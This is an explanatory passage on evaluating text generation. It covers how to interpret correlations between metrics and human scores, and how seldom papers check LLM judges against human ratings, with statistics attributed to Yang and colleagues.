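High correlations can be just as hard to interpret. Several studies have found correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between human scores for apparently very different criteria, such as readability and similarity of meaning. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.95 with readability scores, which in turn correlate at 0.95 with meaning scores. The lowest possible correlation between the metric and the meaning scores is then

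0.95 × 0.95 − √((1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.95²)) = 0.805

If a paper doesn't define its human criterion, readers can't tell which quality the metric is supposed to measure, even if the metric correlates with the human ratings. A metric that responds only to readability can then look like a good measure of meaning.

Papers that use metrics rarely state what the metrics measure. Yang and colleagues checked 183 mentions of metrics in 50 papers by hand. For only 21% of the mentions, two people agreed that the paper stated what the metric measured. The few papers that stated a criterion for BLEU gave different ones, including coherence, retention of content and relevance.

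### Checking LLM judges against people

LLM judges depend on human scores in the same way, but most papers that use them never make the comparison. Yang and colleagues found 254 papers from 2020 to 2025 that explicitly checked a judge against people. How small that number looks depends on the denominator:

| Group of papers | Number | Share that checked the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Used both a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 59% |
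| Used a judge | 679 | 37% |
| All text generation papers, 2020–2025 | 3,334 | 8% |

Yang and colleagues also report that 16% of all papers from 2025 checked a judge. This is twice the 8% for the whole period, largely because the whole period includes years when hardly anyone used a judge. In 2025, 46% of papers used a judge, so about 35% of those papers checked it, close to the 37% for the whole period. Checking has therefore not clearly become more common among papers that use judges.

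These counts are approximate because it isn't always obvious whether a paper made the comparison. Two people reading the same paper agreed about this 76% of the time. The language model that produced the counts matched their combined answers 89% of the time.

Many of the missing checks would have been easy because the researchers already had both sets of scores. Of the 179 papers that used both methods without comparing them, 76% had the judge and the people rate at least one criterion with the same name.

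An LLM judge's agreement with people on one criterion is also weak evidence that it will agree with them on others. LLM judges agreed fairly well with people on overall quality but not on fluency, coherence or how useful a text was for a task. Results for fluency and coherence also varied widely between studies. Yet most published checks concern overall quality and correctness. Mei and colleagues found that about half of the papers they coded used LLM judges, and that 20% of those used them on criteria that no person had rated.

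Some of the variation for fluency may come from studies using the word for different qualities, such as grammar and flow. Yang and colleagues recommend checking a judge separately on each criterion, against a public set of human ratings if one covers that criterion, or against new human ratings of a sample if none does. A paper that does this should print the question it asked people beside the prompt it gave the judge. A useful report might read, "On 200 summaries, the judge's grammaticality scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the average of three evaluators' scores. We did not test the judge on coverage of main points."
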